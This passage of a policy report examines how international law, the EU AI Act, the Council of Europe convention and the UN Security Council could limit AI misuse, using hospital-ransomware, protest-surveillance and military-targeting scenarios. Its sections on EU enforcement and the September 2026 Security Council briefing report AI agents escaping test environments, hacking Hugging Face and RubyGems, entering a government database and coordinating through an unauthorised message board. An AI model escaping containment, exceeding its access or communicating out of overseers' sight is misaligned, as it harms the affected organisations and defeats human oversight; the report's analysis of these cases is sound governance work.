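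Loose wording can be worth accepting if it brings in powerful countries that would otherwise stay away. The Europeans accepted a weaker text to bring in the United States. This helped to secure an American signature, but so far the United States has not ratified the convention.

### The European Court of Human Rights

The better reply to the critics is that other law still covers AI activities outside this convention. All 46 Council of Europe member states belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a court in Strasbourg. People can sue a government there after trying the courts at home. The Court can't rule on breaches of the AI convention, but it can judge whether the same conduct violated the rights to privacy, free expression or life. Its judgments are binding, and it can award compensation.

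The European Court of Human Rights has already judged a case much like that of a government using AI to suppress its own citizens. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police identified him from pictures online and arrested him in the metro a few days later. They did not acknowledge using facial recognition, and Russian law did not require them to record its use, but the Court concluded in 2023 that they had used it. It found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

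The Court can also rule against governments on matters of national security. In 2021 it ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated human rights because the safeguards were inadequate. But it still allowed governments to intercept communications in bulk if they had adequate safeguards.

The Court is slow, and it depends on governments to carry out its judgments. Glukhin waited nearly four years for a ruling, and by then Russia had left the Council of Europe. The Committee of Ministers supervises compliance but has no police to enforce it. The Court called in 2019 for Türkiye to release the philanthropist Osman Kavala and ruled in 2022 that Türkiye had failed to obey, but he stayed in prison. The Court also has no authority over the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel or Uruguay, which have signed the AI convention but don't belong to the Council of Europe.

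### If the convention were in force

When a criminal group attacks a hospital abroad, the looser duty covering private actors applies. If both were parties, the country where the group operates and the country of the model's developer would have to "address" the risk. They might use existing criminal law or rules for AI companies. The convention doesn't define any crime, require extradition or set out a procedure for sharing evidence. Under Article 25, the two governments would exchange information "as appropriate", which might help other hospitals prepare. The explanatory report mentions criminal use of AI, but in a passage about teaching the public digital skills.

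The convention offers more against a government that suppresses its own citizens. An interior ministry that used a model to find protest organisers would be a public authority, so it would have to assess the risks, protect privacy, keep records and offer remedies. The national oversight body could investigate, and other governments could raise the case at the conference. The ministry's obvious defence would be that the protests threatened national security, and no one at the conference could overrule that claim. The organisers could still go to the Court in Strasbourg if their country were a member of the Council of Europe, but probably not until long after their arrest.

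The convention does not apply when an army uses AI to choose targets, because it excludes national defence. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes judged military conduct, and in July 2025 it held Russia responsible for unlawful attacks in Ukraine. Russia no longer recognises the Court's authority and ignored the ruling.

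## Can the European Union enforce limits beyond its borders?

A European Union regulation is law in all 27 member states, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate or fine a company that breaks it without waiting for a national government. The EU's main law on AI is the AI Act of 2024, through which it also applies the Council of Europe convention it has ratified. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, the legal scholar Smuha contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued.

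The Commission's leverage over foreign developers is access to a market of about 450 million people. The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (*Article 2*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and supplies it to others, even free of charge. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, according to *The EU AI Act* (2024), a chart of these duties by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

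### Powers over general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. But the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does this work.

The AI Office begins by talking to the company, an approach the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". If talks aren't enough, it can demand documents, information and access to the model, including its source code, and evaluate the model. No AI summit, UN panel or Council of Europe conference has this authority, which gives the Commission the fifth of the six powers, verification.

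The European Commission can ask the provider of an AI model to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. It can request measures against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern". A provider can also offer its own remedies, and the Commission can make them legally binding, unlike voluntary promises made at a summit.

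The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of a little over $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission fined Google in 2026 and counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum would be about $12 billion, roughly 12,000 times the largest fine under California's SB 53. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum lags behind the current turnover of a fast-growing AI company.

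An actual fine could be much smaller. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and it must hear the company's defence. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Appeals can take years. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.3 billion under competition law over its Android phone software, and Google was still appealing in 2025.

### Duties to prevent misuse, and bans on certain uses

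The strictest duties apply to providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed a model was in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires these providers to test their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

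The risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law therefore obliges providers to try to prevent misuse. But a crime committed with a model doesn't prove that its provider broke the law. The Commission would have to show that the provider's assessment or safeguards were inadequate.

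Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice that helps them demonstrate compliance. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign still have the same duties and must show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

The Act also bans particular practices regardless of the model used, including harmful manipulation and the unfair scoring of people. The Paypers' *EU nears approval of Artificial Intelligence regulations* lists two others, the indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and the use of biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics.

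| | Duties for the most advanced models | Bans on certain practices |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The model's provider | Companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them |
| Example | Reducing the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks | Not building a face database from indiscriminately scraped photos |
| Who enforces | The AI Office | Mostly national authorities; the AI Office for some systems |
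| Usual maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million |

The higher maximum for banned practices comes from Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide by a compliance company.

A new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, combines the two approaches. It covers AI systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) divides responsibility between users and providers, and states what developers owe to people their customers might harm more exactly than most laws do. A user breaks the law by making such images on purpose. A provider breaks it by supplying a system meant for that, or one that can predictably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Regulators judging those safeguards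 must consider foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways of getting around them. A provider that keeps control of its system, for example through a website, may also have to track misuse.

### Exemptions, and companies out of reach

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, a surveillance system that police also use against ordinary crime should remain covered. A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. It also argues that other laws might limit the exemption's effect and that a court ruling could narrow it.

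Article 2 also exempts systems and models made solely for scientific research, along with research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It does not exempt "testing in real world conditions," so it is unclear what law applies if a test meant to stay in a laboratory extends beyond it.

The EU has little leverage over a company with no European business, as data protection authorities have found. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped billions of faces from the internet, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. The Commission would face the same problem with an AI developer that sells nothing in Europe and has no property there to seize. Ordering the developer off the European market would not hurt it, and if it had released its model's weights, nobody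 could recall the copies already downloaded.

### The first test

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and then hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

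These were among the first requests the AI Office had sent to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the security questions included whether models ran in environments they couldn't break out of. The questions about monitoring matter more for misuse, since a company that doesn't watch how people use its model is unlikely to notice someone using it for extortion.

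Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal investigation or fine.

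Both companies can argue that the research exemption covers the incidents because they happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

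The Commission replies that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. Article 55 supports this because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. So does the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which explains when a provider's use of a model in its own system counts as placing it on the market. Purely internal uses are exempt, except for models with systemic risk. Neither text settles what happens when a model causes harm before its provider has used or released it as part of a product. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

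A failure to report might be easier to prove. Soares writes that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software repository. The duty to report already applied then, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

Enforcement also depends on having enough staff. Forty of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin thinks restricting a model's sale is one of the strongest measures, but warns that a provider can say it has shut down the offending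 model and moved to another. Sixty independent experts who advise the Office held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October.

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes that meeting's subject as "loss of control of models", and the cases concern loss of control more than misuse. A successful fine would show that the Commission can penalise an American developer. It would be weaker evidence that the Commission can judge a company's safeguards against misuse, where the model follows a criminal's instructions.

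### Do EU rules become world rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread without a treaty. A company that wants to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make a separate product, and other governments may copy the rules. The EU hoped for something similar with its AI Act. When the Act received final approval, the news platform Nordot reported that the EU wanted the law to help shape the international agenda.

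The argument that EU rules can limit AI beyond its borders is strongest for testing. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so if it tests that model for hacking skills to satisfy the Commission, customers in Kenya benefit too. The argument is weaker for restrictions on sale, because a company can block European users and carry on elsewhere. In 2024, Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images.

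Some governments have passed similar laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also puts stricter duties on riskier uses and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But its penalties are far lower than the EU's, and copying a law's structure doesn't give a country the EU's bargaining power.

The United States has opposed European regulation of its technology companies. Vice President Vance criticised European rules in Paris, and President Trump then threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory and to restrict chip exports to them. In December 2025 his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen much of the EU's digital legislation, from entering the country. These actions make it politically harder for the EU to fine an American AI company, although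 they were not aimed mainly at the AI Act.

The EU has also softened the Act itself. In July 2026 it adopted the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used by police and employers, from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Parliament and Council of the EU blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. In 2025, European companies including Airbus and Mistral had asked for a two-year pause, so American pressure is not the only plausible cause.

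The Omnibus weakened a duty to train staff and simplified registration, but it also added the ban on sexual images and gave the AI Office sole charge of more systems. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The EU can therefore still influence how developers test and protect the models they sell worldwide. It has much less influence over what foreign governments do with them, because a ministry that buys or builds a surveillance system for domestic use doesn't need access to the European market.

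### A gang, a ministry and an army

Virkkunen has warned that advanced AI can write the code for a cyberattack in minutes or hours, while a major software flaw can cost more than €1 million on the grey market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). If a gang used such a model to lock a hospital's records, the Commission could demand that the developer explain how the gang got past its safeguards, and request better ones. It could do this even if both the developer and the gang were outside Europe, provided the developer sold the model there. The developer might also have to report the attack. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to even one death or serious injury, a much lower threshold than California's. But the Commission could not arrest the gang, and if the gang used an open-weight model from a company with no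 European business, the Commission would have almost nobody to act against.

Inside the EU, the AI Act would limit how an interior ministry could search for protest organisers. The ministry could not build a face database by indiscriminate scraping, and police could use live facial recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack. But the Act doesn't clearly ban using a model to map the protesters' friends from phone records and social media posts. The Act's high-risk rules might cover such a system, but they don't apply until December 2027. The ministry could also claim that it used the system only for national security, and an authority in its own country would be mainly responsible for challenging that claim.

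The EU AI Act does not apply to a ministry outside the EU that monitors its country's citizens. The Act's bans also don't stop a European company from selling that ministry a system that would be illegal in the EU, although separate EU export controls cover some surveillance tools.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply when an army, even a member state's, uses AI only for choosing targets. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the passage of the Act that calls international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. A company that sells the same general-purpose model to the public must still test it and manage its risks, but the Commission can't use the Act to make the army disclose how it selects people to strike.

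## Could the UN Security Council impose limits?

The UN Security Council can give orders that bind every UN member state, including those that voted against them or had no vote. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A Security Council order on AI would apply to governments that never join the Council of Europe's convention and, through them, to developers that sell nothing in Europe.

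### Chapter VII of the UN Charter

The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Before using them, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied the term to terrorism, civil wars and, in 2014, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

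The Council can then order measures under Article 41, such as trade bans, arms embargoes and asset freezes, or authorise military force under Article 42. Article 25 obliges all members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives these duties priority over those under any other treaty. States don't have to ratify a resolution, so it can take effect on the day the Council adopts it.

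The Council has no police force and normally acts through states. Its decisions affect a company or a gang only when a government changes its laws, freezes an account or makes an arrest.

Nobody has settled when AI would count as a threat under Article 39. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026, lists this among five gaps in the Council's readiness for AI. The Council's founders expected it to deal with identifiable attackers. An attack that uses AI may involve private companies, systems that outsiders can't inspect and computers in several countries, so governments may not agree on who was responsible.

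### The veto

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention doesn't block a resolution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* reports criticism that growing use of the veto has stopped the Security Council from functioning, for example over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine.

The United States and China host most frontier AI developers, and each can veto a Security Council limit on its own companies. Each can also veto penalties for breaching a limit it had accepted, or the monitoring of compliance. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, which had been reporting on suspected arms deals between Russia and North Korea. The panel closed, although the sanctions remained in force.

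The veto doesn't apply to procedural decisions such as whether to hold a meeting. Nine members can therefore put AI on the agenda as often as they like, which helps explain why the Council has discussed AI much more than it has acted on it.

### Resolution 1540

The closest precedent for a Council limit on AI misuse is resolution 1540, which concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries through a private smuggling network. The main weapons treaties dealt mostly with what governments did, and not every government had joined them. The United States had already called for a resolution, and the five permanent members negotiated a draft for months before showing it to the elected members. At China's insistence they removed a reference to intercepting shipments. The Council adopted the resolution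 unanimously, under Chapter VII, on 28 April 2004.

The resolution gives every state three duties. States must not support non-state actors, meaning people or organisations not acting under a state's lawful authority, who try to get these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring or using the weapons, and against helping anyone who does. They must also control the materials through secure storage, border checks and export licences. Because the bans apply to non-state actors, the permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, gave up none of their own.

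A committee of all fifteen Council members tracks what states do, with the help of a small group of experts. States send reports, and the experts fill in a long checklist of laws and controls for each country. The committee also matches countries that need help with others that can provide it. It decides by consensus and does not investigate suspected violations or prosecute anyone. Its present mandate runs until November 2032.

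About 185 of the UN's 193 members have reported at least once on resolution 1540, many of them years late, and far more countries now have the required laws than in 2004. That is a respectable result for a duty few of them helped write. But the laws are only useful where a government controls its territory. Islamic State made mustard gas and used it in Iraq and Syria in the 2010s, when the resolution had been in force for a decade. The Council has set standards and monitored them, but it has not used its power to impose sanctions on any state simply for failing to carry out the resolution.

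### What a resolution on AI misuse would need

An equivalent for AI would need most of the same parts, but several would be harder to write.

| Part | Resolution 1540 | An equivalent on AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to the peace | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Specified harmful uses of AI by non-state actors |
| What states must outlaw | Making, acquiring or using the weapons | Using AI to make such weapons or to attack services such as hospitals |
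| What states must control | Dangerous materials, equipment and technology | The most capable models, through testing, protection of weights and monitoring of use |
| Who follows up | A committee that reads national reports | A committee with AI experts and access to test results |
| Who is exempt | Governments acting under their own lawful authority | Probably the same |

The drafters in 2004 could take their definitions from existing treaties and export control lists. A state can ban private possession of a nerve agent because it has few innocent uses. But frontier models have millions of innocent users, so a resolution would have to ban particular uses and tell states which models to watch. Governments have never agreed on a threshold for deciding which models those are, as the Seoul ministers found. The Council could leave the threshold to a committee that updates it as models improve,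 much as its sanctions committees update their lists of names.

Open-weight models would be the hardest to control, because an order to secure dangerous materials makes little sense for a model that anyone can download. The Council would have to either require states to stop developers from publishing the weights of models above the threshold, which would affect both American and Chinese companies, or accept that its controls covered only part of the market.

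The Council could also take a more modest route through Resolution 1540, which already obliges states to outlaw the development of biological weapons by non-state actors, whatever tools they use. The materials that states must control under it include technology on national control lists. The resolution's committee could ask every government whether those lists cover AI models that give serious help with such weapons. This would fit the advice of the Center on International Cooperation, which recommends adapting the Council's existing tools because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new AI body. It would not address cyberattacks, such as those on hospitals.

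### Three years of meetings

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley Park summit. According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, speakers discussed both the risks and the benefits. Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the idea of a new UN body for AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that they could not leave AI's development to companies alone.

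The United States held the second meeting in December 2024, and the United Nations listed it as the signature event of the country's month as Council president. Two months earlier, the Council had adopted a presidential statement promising to consider scientific advances more systematically. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Security Council Report, a non-profit that follows the Council's work, lists the statement as the Council's only formal text on the subject up to August 2025. All fifteen members must agree to a presidential statement, but this one imposed no duties on states.

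South Korea organised an open debate on 24 September 2025. One question for members was how the Council could use its tools and mandates against the most immediate risks of misuse (Security Council Report, 2025). The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* records that Poland's president wanted the Council to lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict, and that Yemen's representative feared an uncontrollable escalation if terrorists obtained the technology. Other speakers discussed jobs, internet access and the danger of "digital colonialism". The United States, which had hosted the previous meeting, now rejected any centralised international control of AI.

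The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, concluded that the Council would need a narrower focus if it took the subject further. It also noted Russia's view that the Council would duplicate other UN talks on autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. That is partly true, but only the Council can issue orders under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

### What led to the September 2026 briefing

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial briefing for the 23rd, during the General Assembly's busiest week. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

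The meeting followed the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped test environments. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) adds that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and that some people in the industry were calling for slower development.

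On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government health statistics database. The meeting had already been called by then, but ministers now had a case in which the victim was a state.

These failures of control still matter for misuse, because a criminal could order an agent to do what these agents did without permission. France's argument for involving the Council was mostly about misuse. France said that AI was making expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

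### What the speakers asked for

Jean-Noël Barrot, France's foreign minister, wanted governments to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua, in Chinese). He compared the task to regulating atomic energy (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press).

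Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for frontier AI to be licensed. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He rejected the companies' excuse that competition forces them to hurry, and said they can slow down.

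Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He also wanted fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other about new vulnerabilities. Those warnings could help a hospital even if nobody ever caught its attackers. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that he told the Council no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else.

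Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, wanted AI developers to disclose more. He suggested, among other things, requiring them to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He thought the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. To reduce it, he proposed wider use of open-source tools. That would help defenders, but it would also give attackers more models that no company can monitor.

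### Amodei's ban on AI-made biological weapons

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most specific proposal about misuse. He told the Council that AI was the most important global security issue, and that misuse and loss of control were both too serious to leave to economic or technology ministries. His main example of misuse was a terrorist using a model to build a biological weapon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* that he suggested starting with narrow agreements.

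His proposal had three parts. Governments would first make narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would also build evaluation and verification systems to assess what frontier models can do and check whether other states were keeping their commitments. Finally, they would agree on common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and set up a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that matter to global security.

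The ban is a sensible starting point because hardly any government would defend the conduct it forbids. Biological weapons also threaten every country, since an epidemic that one state fails to prevent can spread to others. In September 2025, President Trump announced that his administration would use AI to help uphold the existing ban on biological weapons. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the plan.

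On its own, though, the ban would change little in law. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits its member states from developing such weapons, and resolution 1540 covers non-state actors. Someone who cultivates a pathogen for an attack is breaking the law with or without a chatbot's help. The new element would be duties for AI companies, such as testing each model for its ability to help with an attack and withholding it if the safeguards fail. Those duties come from the parts of Amodei's proposal on verification and testing standards, which governments would find harder to accept than the ban. It is also unclear whether anyone could check compliance with a ban on weapons uses.

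Restating a prohibition can still be useful. If the Council declared that using AI to make biological weapons threatens the peace, that would be its first finding on AI under Article 39, and later resolutions could build on it. As a precedent, the Council's members declared in 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to peace, twelve years before resolution 1540 imposed duties on every state.

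The meeting produced no agreement of this kind, and no Council resolution on AI appears to have followed by early December. The United States opposed any new structure for global governance there, while China called for international cooperation. Russia said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, made the clearest offer of a next step, but in another forum. He promised to put AI at the centre of the G20, the group of large economies, when Britain chairs it in 2027.

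### Could fear of terrorists prevent a veto?

The permanent members have repeatedly agreed to impose rules on all states when the targets were terrorists. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted resolution 1373, which obliges every state to outlaw the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires states to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, the Council unanimously required states to prosecute people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. That vote is the best evidence that the permanent members can act on a shared fear even during a serious dispute. None of them wants an extremist group to have a biological weapon, and a resolution about non-state actors would not restrict their own armies and police.

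But those resolutions required little of the permanent members, which mostly had the necessary laws already. An effective resolution on AI would require the United States and China to supervise companies that both see as central to their economic and military competition. Even a resolution that restates an existing duty can be vetoed. In April 2024 Russia vetoed one that called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty has forbidden since 1967.

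Agreement on terrorism has also become harder. On 11 September 2026, twelve days before the AI briefing, the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks beforehand, partly over new language on technology. Terrorists' use of AI was a main subject of that meeting and should have been easy to agree on.

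The two arguments are about different resolutions. A resolution that condemned the use of AI for biological weapons and asked the 1540 committee to look into it could plausibly avoid a veto, because it would require no new body and would barely affect AI companies. But a permanent member would probably veto a resolution that obliged states to license frontier models or admit foreign testers. It might change its mind after a catastrophe, as happened with terrorist financing in 2001, but the limits would come too late to prevent that catastrophe.

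Some governments would object to an AI resolution even if all five permanent members supported it. In 2004, India and Pakistan, among others, complained that fifteen states were legislating for everyone else, and an AI resolution drafted the same way would revive that complaint.

### The hospital, the protesters and the battlefield

In November 2024, the Council met to discuss ransomware attacks on hospitals. The head of the World Health Organization told members that such attacks could be a matter of life and death. An American official accused Russia of letting ransomware gangs operate from its territory, Russia objected to the Council taking up the subject, and no resolution followed. In principle, the Council could oblige every state to prosecute these gangs and could freeze the assets of named gang members, as it does with Al-Qaida. These measures would apply even to countries that have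 never joined a cybercrime treaty. But a permanent member that protected a gang could veto them.

A resolution modelled on 1540 would not help people whose own government uses AI against them, because it would exempt governments acting under their own authority. The Council could, however, ban sales of surveillance AI to a repressive government, as it banned sales of arms, including paramilitary police equipment, to apartheid South Africa in 1977. Any permanent member could veto such a ban. In 2007 China and Russia vetoed a resolution on repression in Myanmar, arguing that the country did not threaten international peace.

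A resolution against terrorists' use of AI might leave protesters worse off. In 2001 the Council required states to punish terrorism without defining it, and human rights groups have since accused many governments of using the resulting laws against peaceful opponents. An interior ministry could describe its search for protest organisers as compliance with a UN order.

The Council could add AI targeting systems to an arms embargo on a country at war, as long as no permanent member was supplying or protecting that country. It can't do much about the permanent members' own armies. Kentaro Toyama, an information technology professor at the University of Michigan, told Borenstein and Peltz that in August 2026 a Russian drone had chosen its target autonomously and killed three Ukrainians. Ukraine can describe such attacks to the Council, but Russia can veto any resolution to stop them.

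## What do existing laws on crime, war and human rights already forbid?

Any permanent member can veto new limits in the Security Council, so it matters how much existing law covers. Some governments and lawyers think it covers nearly everything, and that AI therefore needs no international body of its own. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whether the intruder writes the code or asks a model for it. The law of war applies to a strike on a school whether an officer or a computer drew up the target list. The UN's scientific panel gave this view some support in July, writing that most of the instruments needed already exist.

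Laws that don't mention any technology have practical advantages. Legislators don't have to define a frontier model, choose a threshold, or rewrite the law each time models improve. Prosecutors and judges also know how to apply them. But such laws mostly apply after the harm is done, often depend on what a person intended, and do little to regulate the company that supplied the tool.

### The hospital and the cybercrime treaties

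The main treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. About 80 states now belong, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria, but Russia, China and India do not.

Each party must make it a crime under its own law to enter a computer system without permission, damage or delete data, or seriously hinder a system's operation, among other acts. A gang that used an AI model to break into a hospital's computers and encrypt its records for ransom would commit all three of these crimes, as well as extortion under ordinary national law.

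The model's developer would probably commit no offence under the convention. It covers people who make or sell hacking tools only if the tools are designed or adapted primarily for crime and the maker intends someone to use them that way. WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals could rent in 2023 to write fraudulent emails and malicious code, might qualify. A general-purpose model with millions of innocent users does not qualify, however weak its safeguards are.

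The convention is most useful for gathering evidence across borders. Suppose the hospital's attackers rented a model from a company in another country. Every party to the convention must staff a contact point day and night, and police can ask the one in that country to have the company preserve the gang's account records. The company then has to keep them for at least 60 days while the police make a formal request to see them. The records could include every instruction the gang gave the model. If the gang instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no company would have a record of those instructions.

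Parties must also treat these crimes as grounds for extradition if both countries punish them with at least a year in prison. A country may still refuse for its usual legal reasons. If it refuses because the suspect is its own citizen, it must pass the case to its own prosecutors if the other country asks.

International cooperation against cybercrime sometimes works. In February 2024 police from ten countries took over the servers of LockBit, a ransomware group whose partners had attacked a children's hospital in Toronto. Israel arrested a suspected LockBit programmer and extradited him to the United States in 2025. But Dmitry Khoroshev, whom American prosecutors named as the group's leader, is a Russian citizen, and Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens.

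Russia had long rejected the Budapest Convention and called for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted one, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. More than 60 governments signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia, China and Britain, but not the United States. The new treaty covers much the same attacks on computers as the Budapest Convention, and adds crimes such as grooming children online and sharing intimate images without consent. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification and does not appear to be in force yet. The UN's convention on organised crime, which also needed 40 ratifications, took almost three years to come into force.

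The UN convention could bring in the countries whose absence most weakens the Budapest system. But a government that shelters a gang could join and still refuse to help, because a party may turn down any request it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security.

Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others fear that governments will use the treaty against their opponents. Its rules on sharing electronic evidence cover any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of four years or more. Some countries set maximum sentences that long for insulting the ruler or for same-sex relations. An interior ministry could therefore ask another government for an exiled critic's messages. AI makes this worse because the ministry can now use a model to read all the messages and identify the critic's contacts.

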